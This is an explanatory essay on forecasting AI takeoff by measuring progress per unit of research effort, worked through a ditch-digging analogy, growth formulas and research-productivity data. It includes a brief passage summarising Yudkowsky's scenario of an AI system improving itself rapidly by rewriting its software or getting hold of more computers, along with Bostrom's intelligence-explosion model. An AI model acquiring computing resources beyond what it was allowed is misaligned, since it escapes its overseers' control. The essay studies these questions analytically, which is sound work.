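# Measuring technological progress per unit of research effort, and what it implies for the timing of AI takeoff

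## What does it mean to measure the speed of progress by effort?

Technological forecasting means estimating when a technology will reach some level of performance. The usual method is to measure how fast the technology has improved per year and assume that rate will continue. A less common method is to estimate how much work the progress so far required, how much more the rest will require, and how soon people will have done it. The two methods give the same answer if the amount of work per year stays constant. Their answers can differ by decades if it changes, and in artificial intelligence (AI) it has changed a great deal.

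*Research effort* here means whatever goes into advancing a technology in a given period, including researchers' time, computing power for experiments, and now the work of AI systems. *Output* is the measured advance, such as the increase in transistors on a chip or the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given AI performance. Output divided by effort is *progress per unit of effort* (economists call a closely related ratio research productivity). Suppose a home baker spends twelve evenings testing ways to make a good loaf faster, and cuts 24 minutes from the recipe. The evenings are the effort, the minutes cut are the output, and progress is two minutes per evening, whether the evenings fell within a fortnight or across a year.

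*Takeoff* is the passage from AI that does a modest share of human intellectual work to AI far beyond human ability. Its onset is when it begins and its duration is how long it takes, so a late takeoff could still be short. Tom Davidson, who wrote on AI forecasting for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures duration in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Businesses may take much longer to put the AI to use, which Davidson treats as a separate "impact takeoff". He estimated about three years from 20% to 100%, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The same essay explains that such a takeoff would be fast even if progress were gradual, with no sudden jumps.

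### The ditch

Suppose a ditch must be 1,000 metres long, and one digger has dug the first 100 metres in ten years. When will the ditch be finished?

A *past-rate projection* assumes that output per year will stay the same as in the past. The ditch has grown by 10 metres a year and 900 metres remain, so by this projection it will take 90 more years.

An *effort-based projection* uses the amount of progress made per unit of work. Ten digger-years of work produced 100 metres, or 10 metres per digger-year, so the remaining 900 metres will take 90 digger-years. The number of calendar years depends on the size of the crew. If 30 diggers start tomorrow, they will do that work in three years.

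The three-year answer is sensitive to its assumptions, though. The ground ahead may be harder, so that each digger manages only half as much. The diggers may also get in one another's way. For example, 30 diggers in one trench might do the work of only about 5.5 (the square root of 30, used here just to illustrate crowding). The table shows how each change affects the date.

| What happens next | Metres per year | Years to finish |
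|---|---|---|
| One digger carries on alone | 10 | 90 |
| Thirty diggers, each as productive as the first | 300 | 3 |
| Thirty diggers in ground twice as hard | 150 | 6 |
| Thirty diggers who crowd one another | about 55 | about 16 |
| Thirty diggers, with both hard ground and crowding | about 27 | about 33 |
| The crew goes home | 0 | never |

The ninety years in the first row is also the effort-based answer if the crew stays at one. So a forecaster who extends the past rate is still making a forecast about effort, which is that nothing about the crew will change.

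Counting effort can also make the projected date later. Suppose instead that five diggers dug the first 100 metres in those ten years, and four of them have just quit. The past-rate projection still gives 90 years, because the ditch still grew by 10 metres a year. But those 100 metres took 50 digger-years, which is 2 metres per digger-year, so the one remaining digger would need 450 years to dig the remaining 900.

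The example shows that years elapsed are a poor measure of work done. It gives no reason to expect any particular technology to speed up, since that depends on how much research effort goes into it and how hard the problems are.

### Past-rate projections of AI

People have applied the 90-year calculation to AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that AI had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level abilities over the previous twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Hanson concluded that at current rates there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe many centuries. As in the ditch example, 10% in 20 years leaves 180 years, and 5% leaves 380.

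AI Impacts points out in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* ("HLAI" is human-level AI) that the method needs a constant rate of progress. That seems doubtful even from the respondents' own answers. By AI Impacts' count, 44% of the people who answered Hanson said that progress was accelerating, as did 67% of those in a larger 2016 survey. In the 2016 survey, respondents who were judging deep learning or machine learning as a whole gave fractions that implied human-level AI in only 32 years.

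Projecting progress "at current rates" also assumes that inputs will keep growing as they have. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) finds that computing resources have doubled roughly every two years, which comes to about a thousandfold over twenty years. If Hanson's 10% took a thousandfold increase in computing, then 180 more years of the same growth would take ninety more doublings, a factor of about 10^27, which nobody can count on. Growth in computing may stall first, in which case progress will be slower than projected. Or the percentages may never have tracked the work remaining, and the last 90% needs far less than nine times the effort of the first 10%. The second reading seems more likely, given how quickly AI has since improved at language.

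Projections from past rates can also give short timelines. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes one that extends the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia. It assumes that AI will have automated all jobs that people can do remotely once that revenue matches the worldwide wage bill for those jobs, which the essay puts at about 20 trillion dollars a year. On the projected trend, this happens in seven to eight years. The essay calls the extrapolation naive. Hanson's estimate of centuries comes from the same method applied to a different curve.

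### Does work predict progress better than time does?

Manufacturing offers the best test, because it has long records of both cost and production. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number made so far. The rival hypothesis, a generalisation of Moore's law about computer chips, is that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, whatever the volume. Cumulative production is a rough stand-in for how much work people have put into a technology, though it isn't the same as research effort.

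Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using earlier cost data for 62 technologies to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) shows it only slightly ahead of Moore's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

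The contest is so close because Wright's law and Moore's law can both hold when cumulative production grows exponentially, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also points out. Write Wright's law as $c = aQ^{-w}$, where $c$ is cost, $Q$ is cumulative production, and $a$ and $w$ are constants. If $Q = Q_0e^{gt}$, then $c = aQ_0^{-w}e^{-wgt}$, so cost falls by a steady percentage each year, which is Moore's law. Projections from past rates can therefore have a good record even where work drives all the progress, provided that the work keeps growing as it did before. That record is weak evidence of what happens when the growth changes pace.

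Separating the effects of time and work requires a case where the two diverge, such as American military production in the Second World War. Production rose steeply and then fell because of the war, with little regard to what the goods cost. According to a seminar notice from INET Oxford, an economics institute at the University of Oxford, this meant that production, cumulative production and time were only weakly correlated, so researchers could estimate the effect of each. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down*, found that growing experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

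This result only partly supports replacing calendar time with effort. Some of the time trend may reflect work that the production figures miss, such as better machine tools from other industries, but we can't tell from the estimate how much. Still, a forecaster who looks only at calendar time leaves out about half of what happened.

Looking at effort has also helped people make individual forecasts. Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that climate advocates correctly foresaw the collapse in solar and battery prices because they saw investment rising from a low base. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he recalls using similar reasoning to bet that AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as it did in 2016. He made the bet largely because DeepMind had enormously increased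 the money going into Go software, though he also considered an earlier version's results and how DeepMind decided when to hold a match. These are remembered successes and nobody has counted the failures, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

### Which effort?

A ditch has only one kind of effort. AI research has several, and the choice among them moves the forecast. Davidson ran into this in 2021, in an estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. His method treats the past as a series of failed trials and asks how likely the next ones are to succeed. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* lists three things that can count as a trial:

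- one calendar year;
- a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far;
- a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system.

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, assuming that the effort going into AI was typical of a scientific field. Counting researcher-years raised the estimate to 8%, because his preferred source showed the number of AI researchers growing by 11% a year, compared with about 4% in a typical field. Counting computing power raised it to 15%. Davidson warns that all these figures rest on highly subjective judgements, and he deliberately left out how good AI systems already were. Comparing the figures is still informative because they differ only in the unit he used to count attempts.

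Computing power gives the highest figure because so much of its growth is recent. Shulman told Patel that a little more than half of the tenfold increases in computing used for machine learning since 1952 came before 2010, and the rest came after. By that measure, the field has moved about four times as fast since 2010 as it did before.

### Where research differs from digging

The three-year answer assumes that the digger knows how long the ditch is, that every metre takes the same work to dig, that doubling the number of diggers doubles the speed, and that someone can predict how many diggers there will be. Each of these assumptions may fail for research.

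Unlike the length of a ditch, which is on the plan, the distance to human-level AI is a guess, and it may grow as people approach. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that some problems, such as self-driving cars, reveal their full size only after researchers have solved parts of them, so the remaining distance barely shrinks as the field advances. Estimates can be far off even for ordinary software. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, says that his own estimates of how long a coding task will take are often wrong by a factor of two and occasionally by a factor of ten. If the ditch turns out to be 2,000 metres long, the crew of 30 needs a little over six years, and if it is 10,000 metres long, they need 33. If the length was overestimated and the ditch is only 500 metres long, the same crew needs 16 months.

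The second assumption, that metres are alike, fails if later advances take more effort than earlier ones, as in the hard-ground row of the table. It can also fail because of how progress is measured. Douglas and Verstyuk measured the output of AI research in several ways and found that papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the long run, while their index of machine-learning benchmarks (standard tests of performance) doubled in 2.5 to 3 years. The benchmark series is shorter and covers more recent years, which may explain part of the gap. But a forecaster who measures progress in papers per unit of effort will get a very different result from one who uses test scores, and it isn't obvious which measure better tracks the distance to takeoff.

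Douglas and Verstyuk start by assuming, as in the ditch model, that the rate of new ideas equals the number of scientists times a constant rate of discovery. They then add computing hardware as a second input, since thirty diggers sharing one spade do not dig thirty times as fast as one. Progress can also grow more slowly than the number of researchers for other reasons. According to *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, many new AI researchers think alike and work on variations of existing ideas, and extra people hardly help when each step depends on the one before. Tomasik is more hopeful, and suspects that 10 to 50 times the funding would make AI research at least 10 times faster. Even if it took 50 times the funding, the diminishing returns would be milder than under the square root in the table, where a tenfold speed-up would take 100 times as many people.

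How much crowding among researchers changes a forecast date depends on what else is in the forecast. A commenter on *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* changed Davidson's takeoff model so that doubling the number of researchers multiplied research speed by about 1.07 instead of about 1.6. This delayed human-level AI by only two or three years, presumably because much of the progress in the model comes from companies buying more computing power, which the crowding penalty doesn't affect.

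The last assumption, that future research effort can be known in advance, may be the hardest to defend. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that a constant share of computing goes to AI research, but noted that the share had probably changed. Nvidia's revenue, a rough proxy, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Few people in 2010 planned for that increase. A funding crash or a government limit on research could reduce effort just as abruptly. And once AI systems do part of the research, the amount of effort depends on how far the technology has progressed, so a forecaster can no longer project effort first and then work out the date.

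## How does growth in effort change the projected date?

The crews in the ditch example changed size once and then stayed the same. Research fields more often grow by some percentage each year, so the projected date depends on how fast they grow and for how long.

Let $E_0$ be the research effort per year now, $g$ its continuous growth rate, and $W$ the amount of effort still needed. Effort after $t$ years is $E_0e^{gt}$, and the total supplied by year $T$ is the area under that curve:

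$$\int_0^T E_0e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{E_0}{g}\left(e^{gT}-1\right)$$

The project finishes when this total reaches $W$. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{gW}{E_0}\right)$$

In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, Bartlett (1978) derived the same formula to work out how long a stock of oil or coal will last if people burn more of it every year.

The ditch has 90 digger-years of work left and one digger. If the crew never grows, the work will take 90 years (the formula approaches $W/E_0$ as $g$ approaches zero). If the crew grows at 10% a year, $gW/E_0$ is 9, and $T$ is $\ln(10)/0.1$, or 23 years. If that growth stops after ten years, the crew will have done 17 digger-years by then and will have grown to about 2.7 diggers. The other 73 digger-years will take them another 27 years, for a total of 37. The table shows the results for other growth rates and for twice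 as much remaining work.

| Growth of the crew | Years to finish, 90 digger-years left | Years to finish, 180 digger-years left |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks 1% a year | 230 | never |
| None | 90 | 180 |
| 2% a year | 51 | 76 |
| 5% a year | 34 | 46 |
| 10% a year | 23 | 29 |
| 20% a year | 15 | 18 |
| 10% a year for ten years, then none | 37 | 70 |

The first row shows that even a slow decline in effort can greatly delay the projected date. A crew that shrinks at a steady rate can only ever supply a total effort of $E_0/|g|$, which at 1% a year is 100 digger-years, barely enough for the 90 that remain. If the crew shrinks by more than about 1.1% a year, it never finishes.

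### How much do errors about the remaining work matter?

If research effort stays constant, doubling the remaining work doubles the wait. Suppose instead that effort grows 10% a year and reaches ten times its starting level by the original projected date. Doubling the work then adds only about six years, because the extra work begins when effort is already ten times larger. At a constant growth rate $g$, doubling the work never adds more than the time effort takes to double ($\ln 2/g$, or 6.9 years at 10% growth). Misjudging the growth rate may therefore shift the projected date more than misjudging the amount of work. In the same example, with the original amount of work, growth of 5% instead of 10% adds eleven years.

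Bartlett found the same pattern in American oil. Including a hypothetical estimate of shale oil would have doubled the country's remaining reserves. The reserves would then have lasted 63 years instead of 31 at a constant rate of production, but only about 24 years instead of 17 if production grew 7% a year. He concluded that under exponential growth, people can reliably estimate how long a resource will last without knowing its size accurately.

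His own coal figures show the weakness in this. American coal production grew by 6.69% a year from 1860 to 1910. Estimates of all the coal the country could ever produce ranged from 390 billion to 1,486 billion tonnes, nearly a fourfold difference. If production had kept growing at that rate, the smaller amount would have run out around 1967 and the larger around 1990, so a forecaster in 1910 could have felt safe ignoring the disagreement. But production then levelled off for about sixty years because oil and gas met the growing demand for energy. By 1972 Americans had mined only about 50 billion tonnes. At that year's rate of production, even the smaller estimate implied another 680 years of supply.

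The last row of the table has the same problem. Once growth stops, the date is again sensitive to the amount of work, and doubling the work adds 33 years instead of six.

For AI, estimates of the remaining work can also differ by far more than a factor of two. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considers two biological yardsticks for the computation needed to develop AGI: the computation in a human brain over thirty years, about $10^{24}$ operations, and the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about $10^{41}$. He doesn't literally believe that either is the right amount, but the gap between them is about 56 doublings. At 10% growth, 56 doublings take nearly four centuries. If computing power doubled every six months, they would take 28 years, assuming that pace could be sustained. Faster growth therefore greatly narrows the disagreement about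 the date, but doesn't eliminate it.

### Is a long record of failure evidence of a long wait?

The formula gives a reason to discount the argument that a problem must be very far from solved because decades of research have failed to solve it. If effort has long grown at a steady rate $g$, then all past effort adds up to $E_0/g$, and half of it falls within the latest doubling time, which is about seven years at 10% growth. At that rate, fifty years of research amount to only about ten years of work at today's level, and the next ten years will add another 17 if the growth continues.

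Bartlett argued with a friend who was sure that the United States had at least as much undiscovered oil as it had ever used. Since Americans had been using oil for about 120 years, the friend expected the undiscovered oil to last another 120. Bartlett replied that it would last about a decade, or one doubling time, but could not convince him.

The argument can also reverse if a field's funding peaked long ago. Most of the effort the field will ever receive may already be in the past, so decades of failure are about as discouraging as they seem.

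How much to discount past failures also depends on whether each unit of effort has the same chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened, illustrates this. After $n$ failures, it puts the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials at $m/(n+m+1)$. Davidson applied the rule to the 64 years of AI research before 2020, counting each year as one trial, and got a 20% chance of AGI in the following 16 years. If each researcher-year is a trial instead, and the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, those 16 years contain almost five times as many trials as all the years before, and the rule gives 83%.

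Davidson prefers to define a trial instead as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. Steady growth then produces the same number of trials every year, and the answer falls back to about 20%. (He rejects the plain version of Laplace's rule anyway, because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success.) Percentage increases seem the better unit when nobody knows whether the job needs ten times the effort so far or a thousand times. A forecaster who uses them can't dismiss the early decades just because few people were working then.

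Even on that view, the failure to build AGI so far is not a strong reason for pessimism. Davidson found that a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036 had to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Counting the same growth twice

In the cases so far, growth in effort has made the projected date earlier than constant effort would. But if effort was already growing while a trend was recorded, the trend reflects that growth, so the growth alone is no reason to move a projection based on that trend earlier.

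Suppose the crew has been growing by 10% a year for a long time, and a forecaster who doesn't know this plots how many metres it digs each year. The crew now digs 10 metres a year, and that figure rises by 10% a year. Extending the curve gives 23 years for the remaining 900 metres, which is correct if the crew keeps growing. If the forecaster then learns about the crew's growth and adds another 10 percentage points to the growth rate to allow for it, the projection drops to 15 years, which is eight years too early. This counts the crew's growth twice, because that growth was already causing the rise in metres per year.

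The projected date should change only if the crew grows faster or slower than it has in the past. The ditch takes 23 years at the past growth rate, 34 if growth slows to 5%, and 18 if it rises to 15%. A forecaster who extends a curve therefore needs to ask whether effort will grow faster or slower than it did over the period the curve covers.

Trends in AI need this correction because almost all the inputs behind them have grown quickly. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the system can complete half the time. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In his 2025 essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out that the calendar dates on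 METR's graph stand in for several inputs that were all growing rapidly, including computing power, staff, data and capital. The computing power used to train models, for instance, was doubling about every six months. If these inputs start to grow faster or slower, the pace of progress will probably change too.

Barak added that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain, and before long impossible. If inputs double every six months, spending after five years is a thousand times the original, apart from any savings from cheaper chips. He saw no sign at the time that investment was slowing. Still, his point means that a straight line on METR's graph, though it looks cautious, is already a bold forecast about spending.

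Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the correction into a rule:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

The fraction measures progress per unit of effort, with both expressed as growth rates. If the time horizon doubles every seven months while computing power doubles every six, and computing power then slows to doubling every 12 months, the time horizon should slow to doubling every 14 months.

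It may seem odd that halving the growth of computing power should halve *all* progress, since better algorithms contribute as well. The explanation is that finding better algorithms takes computing power too. In the model, algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is experiment compute (computing power used to test research ideas), $\beta$ measures how quickly further gains get harder, and $\lambda$ measures how much more progress comes from more effort at one time. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. That growth rate can hold steady only if $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $E$. So when experiment compute slows, algorithmic progress soon slows in proportion. A forecaster who cuts the growth of computing power but leaves algorithms improving at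 their old rate has made only half of the correction.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that succeed at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Milestones reached before the slowdown are not delayed, and more distant ones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown.

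The rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that each doubling of training compute keeps lengthening the time horizon by the same proportion. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. A single slope on a logarithmic scale explained about 91% of the variation within families, though the largest models fell somewhat below the line. They call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive. The second is that computing power, not labour, limits algorithmic research. This rules out a software feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research without more chips. If labour matters as well, the rule still holds as long as growth in staff slows along with growth in computing power. If the number of researchers (human or AI) keeps growing at its old rate, the delay should be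 shorter.

Davidson had built a similar correction into his probability estimates. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raised his figure for AGI by 2036 only because AI research was growing faster than a typical field. At the typical rate, the figure would not change. If AI research grew at only 3% a year, the figure would fall from 4.2% to 3.2%, which implies a later date even though the field would still be growing.

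Whether a change counts as a departure from the trend also depends on which years the forecaster used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Around the same time, developers had begun to use much more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make them. This was a departure for a forecaster who fitted a line to the years before reasoning models. A forecaster who fits only the steep recent part has already included the change, and would count it twice by adding a bonus for the boom in reinforcement learning. The recent trend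 may also slow, because a new kind of spending can grow very quickly from a small base but may not do so for long.

The acceleration was also uneven, as Epoch AI found none on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests this is because developers hadn't aimed their recent training at such conditions, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If that explanation is right, part of the speed-up on the other measures came from focusing on programming and mathematics, and may not extend to everything else that takeoff would require.

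### Earlier versions of the idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put effort at the centre of his account of takeoff in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). His formula is

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving an AI system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence, so progress per unit of effort is one divided by recalcitrance. Bostrom's formula is therefore the ditch calculation in AI terms. If recalcitrance stays fixed and optimization power grows at a steady rate, the formula gives the completion time derived above.

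Bostrom was more interested in the case where the AI system itself supplies the optimization power. If that power is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is faster than exponential and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 18 months in his example.

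The case for falling recalcitrance assumed that past research effort was constant, when in fact it had grown. As Thorstad (2022) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Bostrom supposed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with "roughly constant" optimization power behind them. That would mean the effort needed to add each unit of capacity halved with each doubling. But Thorstad cites economists' estimate that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom had mistaken the results of growing research effort for a sign that the problems were getting easier.

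This correction is right, but on its own it weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per additional *unit*, not per doubling. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years over that period, it grew about three-millionfold. With eighteen times the effort per doubling, the effort per added transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. With that slower fall, Bostrom's equation still gives faster-than-exponential growth. Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence is not proportional to transistors. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. If intelligence has grown only linearly while effort has multiplied, recalcitrance has risen. The dispute is then mostly about what to count as a unit of output, which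 Bostrom's formula can't settle.

A year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky (2013) asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are. An AI system reinvests when some of its intellectual work goes into making AI systems better, and the return on each round is the additional work the better systems do.

He illustrated this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was $k$, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. Below 1, a reaction dies away; above 1, it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky sketched three corresponding futures for AI:

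- With $k$ below 1, further gains cost so much that even millions of brilliant AI researchers accomplish little more than one.
- With $k$ slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part.
- With $k$ well above 1, an AI system improves itself rapidly, at first by rewriting its software or getting hold of more computers.

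The reactor also shows why past rates can mislead. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, and at each early stage the neutron level rose and then flattened. Fermi correctly calculated that the level would keep rising once the rod came out another twelve inches, whereas anyone extrapolating from the earlier stages would have expected it to flatten again.

How long each round takes matters as much as its return. In the Chicago reactor, $k$ was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. With the same $k$ and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, a return above 1 doesn't by itself imply a short AI takeoff. A system that can improve by rewriting its own code goes through rounds much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories. Yudkowsky had no measurements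 of $k$ for AI and didn't intend the reactor as an argument by analogy. He proposed that each side write down its return curves so that historical evidence could count against some of them.

### Would money and recruits pour in at the last moment?

Bostrom expected optimization power to jump as AI reached the human level, partly because success would attract money and researchers. Tomasik replied that the surge would come earlier, because companies and militaries would invest massively in an AI system that was *almost* as capable as a person. He therefore expected any "Sputnik moment" to arrive well before human-level AI. Some early support for this came in his February 2015 update, where he wrote that AI risk had become a mainstream topic far sooner than he had imagined.

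The timing of a surge in effort affects the onset and duration of takeoff differently. Suppose the last 10 of the ditch's 90 digger-years represent takeoff. If nine helpers join the lone digger only when that stretch begins, takeoff starts after 80 years. If they join at the start, it begins after eight years, which is 72 years sooner. Takeoff lasts one year in both cases. With the early surge, there is also no jump in pace when takeoff begins, and Bostrom's argument depended on that jump.

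Tomasik doubted that recruitment could produce such a jump anyway. There might not be enough AI specialists to hire, and people from other quantitative fields would presumably need years of experience before they had cutting-edge insights. In the ditch example, if the 29 recruits need five years of training, the three-year job takes nearly eight years. Delay matters less in a slow project. If a crew due to grow at 10% a year starts growing five years late, the job takes between 27 and 28 years instead of 23. So human recruits could bring forward a takeoff decades away, but they would contribute little to one lasting only three years. This objection doesn't apply to extra computers, or to copies of an AI system that already knows the field.

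Tomasik guessed that even an all-out arms race would multiply funding by something like 10, or maybe 50, and that going from one human-level AI system to 50 wasn't obviously that important. Whether a fiftyfold increase in effort would move a projected date depends on how fast effort is already growing. In a field growing at 10% a year, it would be 39 years of ordinary growth at once, and any forecast would have to change. But at the pace Barak described for training compute, with a doubling every six months, a fiftyfold increase (between five and six doublings) takes less than three years, so an arms race that spread it over three years would be slightly slower than the existing trend.

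## Does each unit of effort buy less as a field matures?

Most of the projections so far assumed that every metre of the ditch takes the same work. In real industries, progress has usually become more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, documented this by tracking a ratio they call research productivity:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of output}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

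The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a researcher's wage, so money spent on equipment counts as extra researchers too. If 1,000 researchers keep a technology improving by 10% a year, and a decade later the same 10% takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

By this measure, research productivity has fallen in almost every case they examined:

- For computer chips, the result is the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cited against Bostrom. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* gives the average fall in research productivity as 6.8% a year.
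- Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by about 1.5% a year since 1960, while research productivity fell by 4 to 6% a year.
- In medicine, the number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort fell by 3.5% a year, according to MIT Sloan. For cancer, the years of life saved per published study fell by a factor of 1.2, or 4.8 if only clinical trials count. But cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it became less so.
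- In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen about 41-fold.

The blog Nintil notes that a later study using the same method found a similar pattern outside the United States.

These are the cases where Bloom and colleagues could match a record of effort to a record of output. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that they had to drop others. For example, the price of light has fallen enormously, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed, and nobody knew how to add up the research behind them. The remaining cases therefore tend to be technologies with a well-defined research community. AI may be more like light, because it draws on chip design and mathematics as well as the work of its own researchers.

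### A law of motion for research

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for AI algorithms comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, who also worked on the study above. Economists have since applied it to many technologies:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, such as transistors per square millimetre, $E$ is research effort per year, and $dA/dt$ is how fast $A$ is rising. (A constant in front would set the units, but it makes no difference to the results below.)

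The exponent $\lambda$ describes crowding, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If $\lambda$ is one half, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because the rate grows with the square root of their number, as in the crowded ditch example.

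The exponent $\beta$ describes how the difficulty of the problems changes as the technology advances, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. If $\beta$ is 0, a further 1% improvement always takes the same effort. If it is 1, a further *unit* always takes the same effort, as in digging a ditch through uniform ground, so a further 1% takes more effort as the ditch gets longer. Between 0 and 1, each further unit takes less effort than the last, but each further 1% takes more. Above 1, each further unit also takes more effort.

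As before, dividing both sides by $A$ gives its growth rate, $g_A = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. Now suppose effort grows at a steady rate $g_E$. The growing effort raises $g_A$ at a proportional rate of $\lambda g_E$, and the growing difficulty lowers it at a rate of $\beta g_A$. If the technology is advancing too fast for these to cancel, it slows down, and if it is advancing too slowly, it speeds up. Growth therefore settles where $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$, which means

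$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

This ratio, $r$, is the *returns to research effort*, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the same ratio and propose measuring it inside AI companies. They would calculate growth in effort as the average growth in staff, experiment compute and the computing power that runs AI researchers, weighted by how much the company spends on each.

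If $\lambda$ is 1, the equation implies that $A$ is exactly proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power $r$, even when effort is uneven over time. This is Wright's law with research in place of production. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the timing of effort also matters, because a rushed programme wastes more effort.

Erdil and colleagues call the ratio of growth rates a "naive" estimate of $r$, because it is reliable only when both rates have been steady for some time. If the growth rate of a field's effort suddenly rose from 7% to 14% a year, output would take years to respond fully, and the ratio would be too low until it did. If effort growth suddenly slowed, the ratio would be too high until output adjusted.

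### Why chip research became both harder and highly rewarding

Chips come close to steady growth. Research effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is $\ln(18)/43$, or 6.7% a year. Transistor density grew at a steady 35% a year, according to the newsletter What's New Under the Sun. Treated as a continuous rate, this is a doubling every two years. So $r$ is 35 divided by 6.7, or about 5, which means density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort.

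Research productivity fell 18-fold, yet each doubling of effort still yielded about five doublings of density. Both are true because Bloom and colleagues divide density's growth rate by the *amount* of effort, while $r$ is that same growth rate divided by the *growth rate* of effort. If density grows at a constant rate while effort rises 18-fold, research productivity must fall 18-fold, whether density grows by 35% a year or by 1%.

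Crop yields grew at a roughly steady rate, so the research effort behind them must have grown about as fast as research productivity fell.

| | Growth of output per year | Growth of effort per year | $r$ | Result of doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35% | 6.7% | about 5 | density more than 30 times as high |
| Crops | 1.5% | 4 to 6% | 0.25 to 0.4 | yields 20 to 30% higher |

Research productivity declined at similar rates in the two fields, but doubling research effort produced far more progress in one than in the other. A forecaster who knows only that ideas in another field are "getting harder to find" therefore can't tell which of the two that field resembles.

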